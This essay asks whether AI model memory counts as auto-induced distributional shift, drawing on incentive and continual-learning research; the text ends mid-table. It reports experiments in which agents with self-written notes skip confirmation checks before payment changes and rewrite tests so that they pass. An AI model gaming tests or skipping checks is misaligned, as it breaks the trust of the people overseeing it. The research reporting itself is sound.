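# Does memory-based personalization count as auto-induced distributional shift?

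## How assistant memory works and what auto-induced distributional shift means

Memory-based personalization means keeping notes about each user of an AI assistant and giving the assistant those notes in later conversations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer it, as do many companion apps. In machine-learning research, auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) means that a system changes the mix of inputs it later receives.

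Assistant memory looks related to auto-induced distributional shift because a note that an assistant writes about a user today becomes part of its input next week, so its behaviour alters its later input. "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift", the 2020 paper that introduced the term, raises a more specific concern that a learning system might come to change its users because changed users raise its score. Stored memory could be an example of the shift, of that concern, of both or of neither. Hardly anyone has put the question in exactly these words, and most of the relevant work addresses related problems.

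### One fact on its way through a memory system

A large language model turns input text into output text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers fix before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that such a model learns nothing from its conversations. Its only input is its context, the text that the surrounding software supplies: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. A new conversation starts with none of the old text. A memory system stores some text outside the context and adds it back in later conversations.

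Suppose a user tells a travel assistant that she is vegetarian. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization*, a January 2026 tutorial for developers, has working code for this sort of case. During the conversation, the model calls a tool (a small program it can trigger) to save a note containing a line of text, a date and two or three keywords. The note goes into a temporary list for that session. After the session, a separate job merges that list with the long-term notes from earlier sessions, removing duplicates and resolving contradictions. The job should add her vegetarianism to the long-term notes and leave out requests that apply to only one trip, such as a window seat on a particular overnight flight.

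Weeks later she opens a new conversation to plan another trip. Before the model responds, the software pastes the long-term notes into the system prompt, the block of instructions at the top of the context. She asks where to eat, and the model suggests places with vegetarian food because its context includes a note that she is vegetarian. The model's weights are the same as before, but the text outside the model, which OpenAI calls the "state layer", has changed.

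The tutorial is a guide for outside developers, not ChatGPT's own code, though the stages are much the same elsewhere. The collection of notes is the memory store, and the rule or model that decides what to add, change or delete is the write policy. The write policy matters because it governs how notes are merged. OpenAI describes merging as the most sensitive and error-prone stage, since it can turn a guess into a lasting fact or delete something that mattered. The tutorial's example takes notes only from what the user explicitly says. More advanced agents, according to the tutorial, can also use tool results and full records of their own activity, in which case the system's memory is built partly from its own output.

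Some researchers count all this as learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* uses the term "storage-based continual learning" for systems that write to an external store and read from it in later sessions, and "parameter-based" only for systems whose weights change after deployment.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small share of users in February 2024. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details unprompted. ChatGPT used a tool named "bio" to add, update or delete saved memories. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026)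 found that users had not explicitly requested 96% of the 2,050 entries examined.

These "saved memories" launched more widely in April 2024. The system wrote them only during a conversation and then rarely changed them, so they went out of date and could contradict each other. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a store that holds both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

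In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its announcement of the current system, this was the first version of a method the company calls dreaming, in which a background process reviews many past chats and selects what to keep. A much-expanded version, Dreaming V3, began to reach paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026. KOSMO's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a German-language news report, says that it has since been spreading to more countries and plans.

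With dreaming, the store is more like a running digest than a list. A saved memory stays the same until someone deletes it, but OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that details from past chats can change as ChatGPT revises what is useful to keep. The background process can rewrite a note that the user is going to Singapore in July as a note that she went there in July 2026, even if she hasn't mentioned the trip again. Users can read and correct a summary page, and they can switch back to the old list. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary may leave out details and that memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

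OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory against three aims. Memory should carry useful context forward, so that someone who has already described her underwater camera can ask for compatible parts without describing it again. It should follow preferences and constraints, so that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. It should also stay current, so a note about a birthday party "next Saturday" has to change when Sunday comes. For the first aim, the testers write prompts that require a fact about the user and credit the model for using it correctly. For each aim, as OpenAI describes it, the testers compare ChatGPT's answers with the user's facts and tastes, which they take as given. They don't measure whether a year of personalized answers has changed those tastes.

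The weights are "frozen" only in the sense that they stay fixed while people use a given model. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has the relevant setting on. So what a user tells ChatGPT can quickly affect the answers she gets later, through the memory store, and can also affect a future model's weights through training.

### What auto-induced distributional shift is

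A distribution here is the mix of cases a system handles, meaning how often each kind of input appears and which response tends to go with it. Developers commonly assume that this mix will be the same in use as it was in training. When it differs, the change is called distributional shift. For example, a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data may make worse predictions when it snows in winter, but the program did not cause that shift.

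Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where the system itself causes the change. Their leading example is a news recommender whose designers score it on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its readers until their clicks are easy to predict, and the score is the same either way. They regard changing the readers as a kind of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of doing it.

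"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes two kinds of shift that a recommender might cause, using terms from earlier literature. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs arrive, P(input). For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates. Concept shift is a change in the response to a given input, P(response | input), as when the same reader's interests change. One mechanism is the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to judge a claim more accurate if they have seen it before. This presumably makes them more interested in similar stories later.

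Both kinds of shift can occur with an assistant. Covariate shift occurs if people who once asked it for help with spreadsheets start asking about their marriages, or if people who dislike its manner leave. Concept shift occurs if a user who used to rate blunt criticism highly starts giving the same criticism low ratings after months of warm replies. Either shift is auto-induced only to the extent that the assistant's own behaviour caused it, since people also change for many other reasons.

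ADS is not a fault in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake, the predicted crashes do not happen, and the system's later data contain fewer crashes. On their account, the change in the data is acceptable if it serves the system's intended purpose. The alert was meant to reduce crashes, whereas the news recommender was not meant to make its readers more predictable.

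Memory is meant to cause one shift of this sort. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised that users would no longer have to repeat themselves. A user who relies on memory stops typing out her dietary rules, so the assistant's behaviour makes her messages shorter. That is a change in the distribution of its inputs on any reading of the definition, but it seems harmless. Showing that memory causes some ADS therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should worry about it.

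### Incentives: present, hidden, revealed, pursued

The 2020 paper raises a worry about incentives. Under its definitions, an incentive for a behaviour is present when the behaviour would raise the system's performance on the measure in use. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

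An incentive is "hidden" when a behaviour would be rewarded but nothing in the training process leads the learner towards it. The term does not refer to a secret motive. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, a model would get a better test score by fitting itself to the test questions, but developers hide that incentive by keeping the questions out of training.

The news recommender shows how an incentive can move from one state to another. Suppose some types of reader are easier to predict than others. Driving away the hard-to-predict readers would then raise the recommender's score, so the incentive to do so is present. If the recommender is a myopic learner, one that trains only on the immediate result of each action, it gets no signal about which readers come back next month, and the incentive stays hidden from it.

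If a slower outer loop runs several versions of the recommender side by side and keeps the ones with the best results, it will keep versions that happened to drive off the awkward readers, because those score better. The incentive to drive readers off is now revealed to the outer loop, although the scoring rule hasn't changed. The paper's experiments examine this step. Even so, the system might never pursue that incentive. Which articles repel which readers may be too hard to learn, or another strategy, such as changing the interests of the readers who stay, may raise the score more.

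In a footnote that matters for memory, Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour, which "may still occur incidentally". A recommender with no revealed incentive to change people's tastes may still change them as a by-product of its recommendations. Hiding the incentive also doesn't give the recommender an incentive to keep tastes as they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often better, since people should be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument. A system can therefore cause a great deal of ADS with no revealed incentive to cause any, and it can have an incentive for years without producing a shift.

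### Two routes for feedback

A little notation keeps the possibilities apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x | the message that the user sends | a request for dinner ideas |
| m | the memory store | a list with the line "user is vegetarian" |
| y | the system's output, including any call to a memory tool | a set of recipes |
| u | the state of the user: preferences, habits, use of the product | what she likes to eat, how she rates recipes |

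After each exchange the store and the user may both be different. Writing the new values with a prime:

m′ = W(m, x, y)

u′ = U(u, y)

W applies the write policy, taking the old store, the message and the output and returning the new store. U stands for whatever effect the output has on the person, and is not a program. It excludes other influences on the person because only changes the system causes are relevant to ADS. The model produces y from x and whatever part of m the software retrieves, using frozen weights that neither equation changes. The system has no direct access to u, which is reflected only in later messages and ratings.

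The store equation is a simpler version of one in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which examines at length how agents can improve through memory while the underlying model stays unchanged. In that equation, the next memory state depends on the current state, the latest experience and the memory policy. Experience explicitly includes the agent's own actions, which is why y appears inside W. The paper also distinguishes changes in the store from changes in the policy that manages it. m can keep changing for years while W stays as its designers left it. The paper also notes that a changed store has no effect until the system retrieves the new content into its context and uses it.

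ChatGPT's two memory designs fit the equation slightly differently. With saved memories, the text that the model sends to the "bio" tool is the entry, so y contains the entry. With dreaming, a background process applies something like W to many conversations at once, and m can change just because time passes, as with the Singapore trip.

Feedback can now take two routes. Suppose a user asks for a week of vegetarian dinners because a friend is coming to stay. The assistant supplies them and, in passing, refers to "your vegetarian diet". A background job later reads the conversation and records that she is vegetarian. From then on her recipes contain no meat. The output has altered the store, the store has altered the later context, and the later context alters the next output. She eats exactly what she always ate. This is feedback through the store. (The case is invented. In its account of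 dreaming OpenAI does not say how much weight the process gives to ChatGPT's own side of a conversation, so how often ChatGPT goes wrong in this way is an open question.)

Or suppose the dinners are so good that she gives up meat. Next month her messages are about lentils, and she gives a poor rating to a steak recipe that she would once have given top marks. The assistant's output has changed the user, which has changed her later messages and ratings. This feedback runs through the user, so an assistant with no memory of past conversations could have had the same effect.

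The routes can also combine. A mistaken note leads the assistant to suggest vegetarian recipes for months, she comes to like them, and the note becomes true. The note reads the same throughout, so no one could tell from the store alone when it stopped being an error. Clearing the store would reveal more, because it immediately ends the feedback through the store but doesn't reverse any change in her tastes.

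The 2020 definitions apply directly to feedback through the user, since the paper's recommender acts on people and stores no notes about them. They apply less obviously to feedback through the store, because the answer depends on what counts as an assistant's "inputs". If the input is only the user's message, x, then adding a note to m doesn't shift the input distribution unless u also changes. If the input is everything in the context, including retrieved notes, the distribution shifts in the first conversation where the assistant retrieves the note.

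Whether memory-based personalization counts as auto-induced distributional shift depends on two questions. The first is whether there is a shift, meaning whether y changes the distribution of later inputs through m or u, and whether m counts as input at all. The second is whether there is an incentive that something acts on. That requires a score that the shift would raise and a process that would learn to cause the shift because of the score. The process might be the frozen model working from its notes, the write policy, or the company choosing between versions of the product. The woman with the visiting friend could get the wrong recipes for a year without anybody's score going up, and that would still clearly be a shift on the broader reading of "input".

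## The view that memory counts because it changes the system's own inputs

The simplest answer to the first question is that a memory system obviously causes a shift. Krueger and colleagues describe ADS as "an algorithm causing a change in the distribution of its own inputs", and a memory system seems to do this whenever it saves a note. Hardly anyone has defended this view at length in these terms. It draws on research on continual learning, long contexts and note-keeping agents, but applying that research to ADS is an inference.

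### The definition read literally

The argument is that the assistant's behaviour feeds back through the memory store and changes the mix of contexts it receives, which is all that the definition of auto-induced distributional shift requires.

Krueger and colleagues exclude shift that would have happened anyway, which suggests testing whether the system's inputs still change when it can't write to memory. Under this test, notes count as a shift the system causes, because the store stays empty if nothing writes to it. The test doesn't involve a score, an incentive or a change to the weights. In their simulated news recommender, they built the shift into the environment and then examined whether a different training method made it faster or larger.

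The 2020 paper's introduction uses the term for changing the distribution of users "such that predictions are easier to make". A note about someone's diet need not do that, so this passage fits the broad, literal reading less well. But the paper's later definition drops that condition. The collision alarm would not meet the condition either, because its predictions come out false when drivers brake, so the broad reading fits the paper better.

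A critic could also say that the user causes the change, since the stored facts are hers. That is nearly true in some cases, such as when she dictates a note word for word. But users had not explicitly requested most of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues examined. For those, the system had chosen what to save and how to word it.

### What returned text does to a model

A shift in inputs would matter little if models ignored the extra text. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI ignore it. In one experiment, an agent first did a low-stakes coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session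 with a high-stakes task, such as a change to a payment, where looking around would reveal a reason to check first.

Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The later tasks were the same in both conditions and only the store of notes differed, so the feedback came through the store without any change in the user.

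Liang and colleagues also loaded the raw transcript of the first session in place of the note. Transcripts raised the rate too, to between 10% and 60%, but notes had the larger effect in all eight comparisons for these two models. The user had said the same things in both cases, so the extra effect came from the agent's own wording. This fits with a rating exercise in which 93% of 599 notes were broader than the instruction behind them. One recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Notes from emotional conversations also had broad effects, making models too generous or too harsh about users' work.

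These rates don't estimate how often a commercial assistant goes wrong, because the researchers scripted the first sessions, simulated the later ones, and chose later tasks to which the notes should not apply. They also loaded each note automatically, whereas a real product might never retrieve it. The experiments do show that a model's own text can come back as input and change what it does.

In an earlier paper, *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied accumulating text more generally. They asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the same question again. In the debate condition, two assistants from different model families took opposite sides on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, with three runs for each pair of models. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted by 54.7%. This is the share of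 answers that changed, since the measure is a choice between two positions. When the other assistant tried to persuade it by supplying relevant facts, the figure was 72.7%.

The shifts were smaller for other models and activities. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs shifted by 24.9% after debate. GPT-5's shifted by 13.5% after it read long political texts and by only 1.7% after it did its own web research. Debate also changed the models' actions. When they had to choose a tool or action that implied a stance, both shifted by about 40%.

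The headline figure needs to be read with care because Geng and colleagues chose safety queries that one model would answer and the other would refuse, which left plenty of room for a shift. They measured the shifts immediately and did not test whether the shifts lasted. The text built up during a single run and was never saved and loaded into a new session. GPT-5 was also facing an opponent that argued with it, which most people making everyday requests don't do.

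Geng and colleagues' result also does not by itself establish ADS. They compare p(y | x, ∅) with p(y | x, c), the model's answers to the same question without and with the accumulated context c. This comparison measures how the output responds to a changed context, but not whether the model caused the change. In a debate the model partly caused it, since its own turns are in c, but in the reading task the researchers supplied the text.

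In one follow-up test that does bear on memory, they blanked out the sentences most closely related to each political question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. The test covered only two models and ten questions, but its result fits with the finding that notes about coding chores affected decisions in everyday life. Stored text may therefore change answers on subjects it barely mentions.

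Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that this could matter for safety, because new beliefs can change a system's effective alignment (how well its aims fit what people want from it) while its trained values stay the same. Suppose an agent has learned to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people, then concludes that some AI systems count as people and saves that conclusion. It would then apply the same values to those systems. Herd thinks developers will struggle to block such conclusions without also blocking the useful discoveries they want agents to remember.

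There was little evidence when he wrote. He cited reports of ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware, which some people had linked to its memory, but he called these signals noisy. He also suggested running controlled tests with existing memory systems. Liang and colleagues' experiments come close to that, but the beliefs in their notes are about what one user permits, which is very different from a new view of who counts as a person.

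### Memory as a level of continual learning

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi and colleagues, gives the fullest framework for treating memory as change in a deployed system. The framework sorts systems by what carries past experience forward.

| Level | What carries experience forward | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | nothing | each query stands alone |
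| CL1, in-context | the current conversation | until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | an external store | across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | changed weights or other system parameters | across sessions |

ChatGPT's memory is one of the paper's examples of CL2. In this scheme, a system with fixed weights and a memory store does not count as frozen, so "frozen" has a stricter meaning than it does in "frozen weights".

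The paper's update rule resembles the earlier equation for the store, but it covers the system's whole internal state, z, which may include earlier messages and weights as well as memories. It also takes in any feedback r from the environment. With x for the input, y for the output and F for the rule:

z′ = F(z, x, y, r)

The system draws its next output from p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so the probability of each answer depends only on the question x.

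The paper also describes a loop that sounds much like ADS. A system's output can affect its later inputs, either because users react to it or because the system picks its own next input, for instance by choosing which tool to call. The paper adds that in CL2, stored content can bias what the system retrieves and so reinforce itself.

The paper's notation counts against the literal reading, despite what looks like strong support for it. Memories are part of z, the system's state, while x is the input that arrives from outside. On this account, saving a note changes the state but doesn't change the inputs until a user does something differently. The paper therefore supports the claim that memory is a form of learning, but not the claim that every new note shifts the input distribution.

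One awkward exception concerns how notes reach the model. If the model searches its notes with a tool call, the results are an input it chose, but if the surrounding software pastes the same notes into the system prompt, they are just part of the state. It would be odd for the answer to depend on this engineering choice, since the model reads the same words either way.

Researchers disagree about whether memory is learning. In an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez says that an assistant recalling earlier chats is only looking things up in its context, and he reserves "continual learning" for changes to weights. He gives a practical reason for the narrower usage: a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Barez also co-wrote the paper that counts storage as a level of continual learning.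 The dispute mostly doesn't matter for ADS, since the definition doesn't require any learning.

### Where the system ends

Whether a note is an input depends on where the system ends and its environment begins. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) used two boundaries within one design.

One of their test problems has a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, and the positions in between look alike, so its observations there don't indicate which way to go. A single bit of external memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading point and to 0 at the loading point, then drives right while the bit is 1 and left while it is 0.

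The learning program that steers the cart has no memory of its own. One of its actions is to change the bit, which is part of its next input. Peshkin and colleagues compare this to writing a grocery list or leaving a book by the door, where a person changes what she will see later so that she doesn't have to remember. If the system is the program alone, it clearly alters its own inputs. But they also call the program and the bit together the "entire agent". The bit is internal to that larger system, whose only inputs are what the cart observes on the track.

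An assistant with memory has the same two layers. The language model is like the steering program, because it responds only to its context and the notes reach it from outside. The whole product is like the entire agent, because it contains the notes and takes the user's messages as input. Someone who studies the model and someone who studies ChatGPT can therefore disagree about whether a note is an input without either being wrong.

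More recent work also allows both boundaries. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, examine cases where the environment serves as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees some different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows a reader where she stopped. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about what comes next.

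In the simulations, agents learned to find a goal on a grid. A simple learner that could see the shortest path earned more reward with 16 adjustable weights per action than one with 64 weights and no visible path. Nobody had designed the agents to use the path as memory. By the strict definition, though, a mistaken note is not an artifact of the fact it is supposed to record. If an assistant's memory contains "user is vegetarian" but the user eats meat, the note affects the assistant as a true one would, but it doesn't guarantee anything about her.

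The choice of boundary should depend on the purpose. A tester checking whether pre-release results still hold should count the notes as input, because the tests may have used an empty memory store. Someone worried that assistants change people should count only what people send and how they respond.

### The same user measured both ways

An invented example shows how much this choice matters. A user asks her assistant about topic A half the time and topic B the other half. The memory store is empty at first and later contains the note "interested in A".

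In case one, only the notes change, and she still asks about A half the time. In case two, the share of her messages about A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The total variation distance measures the size of the shift. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in each kind of input's share, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For her messages in case two, it is ½(|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3.

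| What counts as input | Case one: only notes change | Case two: share of A rises to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages | 0 | 0.3 |
| Messages plus a note loaded every time | 1 | 1 |
| Messages plus a note loaded only for topic A | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When the software loads the note every time, the wider measure reaches its maximum in both cases, because no earlier context contained the note and every later one does. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a user whose interests have changed from one whose interests haven't. Selective loading gives lower values, but the measure still reaches half its maximum in case one, where the user hasn't changed.

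The narrower measure needs care too. Counting topics misses concept shift, such as a change in how she rates the same kind of answer. The assistant also may not have caused the whole 0.3 rise in case two. If she has started a new job and would have reached a share of 0.7 anyway, the assistant caused only the last 0.1.

So the wider measure counts every newly retrieved note, however harmless, while the narrower one requires evidence about the user.

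### Ordinary conversations and persistence

If text that a system wrote counts as a change to its own inputs, then every chat with more than one turn is a case of ADS, because the assistant's first reply stays in the context when the user writes again. Even a single reply would count, because a language model produces it in small pieces, each of which becomes input for the next. A definition that covers every sentence a chatbot writes may seem too broad to be useful.

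Defenders of the literal reading can accept this consequence. Krueger and colleagues accept something nearly as broad when they say that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, typically encourages ADS as a way to improve performance. For example, a cart that drives along a track changes what it sees next. Defenders can reply that memory's effect lasts longer than that of an ordinary chat, and that this difference of degree matters in practice.

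A misunderstanding can spoil the rest of a chat. If the system saves it to memory, it can also turn up in later conversations about other things, after the user has forgotten what prompted it, and she can no longer clear it by starting a new chat.

Persistence also lets changes build up. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had agents maintain a note through ten sessions of legitimate repairs to out-of-date software tests. The agents often recorded a general procedure of updating the test whenever it disagreed with the code. The researchers then gave them a benchmark on which only cheating would make the tests pass. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 29% of the time without memory and 74% of the time with such notes, though Claude Fable 5 was barely affected.

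A stored effect can also outlast its original cause. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent a cautious description of itself, replaced it with a decisive one, and let the agent build up memories while users rewarded speed. He then restored the cautious description but kept the memories. The decisiveness score of the agent's responses had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the description lowered it only to 5.4. About two-thirds of the change remained, or (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, so it shows that the effect can happen but is weak evidence of its usual size.

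The end of a session is still not a sharp boundary. Herd defines memory as learning that lasts beyond one session but acknowledges that chat history alone may be enough to shift a model's beliefs, and the debate results support this. A chat that a user keeps open for three months may carry more information forward than a note the user deletes the next morning.

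## The view that a frozen model has no incentive to shift anything

The case against counting memory starts from the fact that saving a note, however long it lasts, does not change the model's weights. Krueger and colleagues were concerned about learners, systems whose later behaviour depends on how well their earlier behaviour scored, and a model with frozen weights is not one. If a user comes to rely on her assistant and rates it more highly as a result, her ratings do not change the weights. On this view, memory may cause plenty of drift, but only as a side effect.

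Nobody seems to have defended this position at length for assistant memory. Its parts come from the 2020 paper and from incentives research on recommenders, thermostats and simulated mice, so applying them to memory is an inference.

### No learner, no revealed incentive

The argument depends on the definition of "revealed", which concerns what a learner would pick up with enough training. A frozen model gets no further training, so it can't pick up anything from what a user does later. The tests in the 2020 paper fit this reading because they compare learning algorithms. Krueger and colleagues train each algorithm in a small artificial environment and observe its final behavior. A tester could describe such an environment to a frozen model in a prompt, but the result would be hard to interpret because it might depend on the wording.

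This supports a narrower claim than "no incentive", because an incentive can exist even when nothing is learning. If a company measures satisfaction, and flattering notes make users more satisfied, there is an incentive to write flattering notes. Freezing the weights at most hides it. Krueger and colleagues say developers commonly hide such incentives, for example by training offline (on data collected beforehand), but call this "potentially brittle". A developer who doesn't know the incentive exists may reveal it by changing the set-up, for example by retraining on user chats.

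The view that a frozen model has no incentive to shift anything is consistent with all the experiments on how stored text affects a model. No one has shown that the agents' overbroad notes about skipping checks raised a score. The notes look like the incidental behaviour that the 2020 paper's footnote allows for.

### Side effects and means

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the difference between a side effect and a means with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream. The long path is worth 1 point, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent pushes him and collects 10.

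Farquhar and colleagues instead train the agent on a score that treats the person as still standing on the path, whatever the agent does to him. Pushing him gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way. If one of its random actions happens to knock him in, it takes the short path. The agent will exploit a change that has already happened without causing the change in order to exploit it.

A memory assistant could behave similarly. Its recipes give a user a taste for lentils, a background job records the taste, and the assistant then suggests more lentil recipes. The assistant has changed her taste and is now using that change, but this doesn't imply that it suggested the first recipe in order to do so.

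Farquhar and colleagues also reran the simulated news recommender from the 2020 paper. When they removed the incentive to change readers' preferences, the preferences still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated readers always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it shows each reader the same topics more often.

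That last result makes the negative view less reassuring. Memory is meant to make answers fit the user better. If real tastes respond to repetition as the simulated ones do, a better memory would produce more drift, even if nothing in the system had an incentive to cause it. But the simulation assumes that tastes respond this way, so it can't show how strong the effect is in real people.

Farquhar and colleagues call something "stable" if it is unlikely to come to harm unless an agent is trying to influence it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the thing it might affect is stable. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them, but they consider stability hard to prove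 and a matter of degree. Whether a user's tastes are stable under a year of tailored answers is a separate question from whether the assistant has an incentive to change them.

### The causal-diagram criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal way to separate means from side effects. It uses a diagram with a decision, the things the decision affects, and a utility, which is the score the system is supposed to maximize. Arrows run from causes to effects. The system can have an "instrumental control incentive" on something if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the utility.

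In the diagram for a recommender that aims for clicks, a path runs from the chosen posts through the user's opinions to her clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence her opinions. If the posts changed her opinions but her opinions didn't affect the score, the path would stop there and there would be no such incentive, even if every optimal policy changed her opinions in the same way.

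The underlying definition compares two expected scores. Let R be the score, c what the assistant can see when it decides, and u the state of the user. There is a control incentive on u if, for every optimal policy, some alternative output d gives

E[R with u as it would be after d | c] ≠ E[R | c]

The comparison changes only u, the user's tastes, and keeps everything else as it would be under the optimal policy. Suppose the best policy is to give warm answers, which earn an average later rating of 0.8. If the user received the same warm answers but her tastes developed as if they had been blunt, the average rating might fall to 0.6. In that case, the policy affects the score partly through her tastes, so there is a control incentive on them. If the average would still be 0.8, this comparison reveals no incentive, even if the warm answers changed her tastes a lot.

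A memory assistant's write policy decides what to save. A saved note can affect a score in two ways. It can make a later answer more correct or useful, which improves that answer's score. It can also shape later answers that change the user's tastes, and therefore her ratings. Whether a score reflects either effect depends on how the developer made the write policy.

| How the developer made the write policy | Incentive on the store? | Incentive on the user? |
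|---|---|---|
| Wrote a fixed prompt, with no score for notes | no | no |
| Trained it on correct answers to later questions, all written in advance | yes | no |
| Trained it on later ratings from users whom the answers could change | yes | yes |
| Trained it on ratings predicted from the user's original tastes | yes | no, if the predictions leave out the answers' effect on her |

With a fixed prompt, a developer writes an instruction such as "save lasting facts about the user" and a general-purpose model follows it. The diagram still has arrows from the note to the user, but they don't lead to a utility. If someone added the company's satisfaction figures as a utility, the diagram would then allow an incentive. But the definition is about policies that are optimal for the utility, and a prompt written once and never tuned may not be optimal for anything. The model following the prompt was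 also trained, so its policy may still have trained habits even when the prompt is fixed.

If the write policy was trained in advance, whether it has an incentive to shift anything depends on how it was scored in training. Developers usually want it to have an incentive to change the memory store, since notes are meant to improve later answers. It has an incentive to change the user only if the score depended on how the answers affected her.

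Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding recommenders for predicted clicks instead of real ones, and the table's last row adapts this remedy. The diagram shows only where an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and whoever draws it must already know what affects what.

### The adaptation criterion

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) instead ask whether a system is an agent. They define an agent as a system that would have settled on a different policy if its actions had had different effects.

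In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse chooses between going left and going right, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If an experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't change when somebody widens the pipe. A thermostat is in between. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. So the thermostat counts as an agent only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues treat a frozen reinforcement learning policy the same way, since it would generally change only after retraining.

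They also propose using this kind of adaptation to test whether a system is trying to influence something or merely influences it. To apply the test to memory, suppose users begin to find remembered details creepy, so that mentioning a toddler's love of jellyfish now lowers a rating it once raised.

An assistant with a fixed prompt would keep saving and mentioning such details, so by itself it fails the test. It passes if the system includes the developer, who would have written a different prompt on learning of the change. A frozen write policy that went through training would also keep saving and mentioning them, so it too fails by itself. Whether it passes together with its training again depends on the score. If the developer trained it on users' ratings, training with the new, warier users would have produced different notes. If the developer scored only the answers to questions written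 in advance, the users' unease would not have affected training, and the notes would have been the same. In that case the system has no directed influence on how users feel, even if it includes the training process.

The two criteria mostly agree on these cases but differ on the last row of the table. Kenton and colleagues examined the proposal to reward predicted clicks and found its diagram ambiguous. Developers commonly build a click predictor from data on people who had already reacted to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictor would be different, and so would a recommender trained on it. The recommender may then be influencing people in a directed way, although its diagram has no path from their changed opinions to the score. A predictor of memory users' ratings could have the same problem.

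By both criteria, a frozen model on its own has no incentive to shift anything. However, Kenton and colleagues think that a search for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Anyone defending the view therefore has to explain why the model should be tested alone. Systems that adapt through text may also be an exception. For example, the agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) edits a list of written rules when its environment changes, while its language model stays the same.

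### What "myopic" can mean for a language model

Defenders of the negative view might add that language models are short-sighted by nature, since pretraining teaches them to predict the next word or word fragment in existing text. Krueger and colleagues write that "myopic learners have no incentives to cause distributional shift", because a shift can only improve future performance. But "myopic" has several meanings for a language model. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three and considers whether pretraining produces each kind of myopia.

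| Kind of myopia | What it rules out | Does pretraining produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | any thought about the future | no, because looking ahead can help predict the next word |
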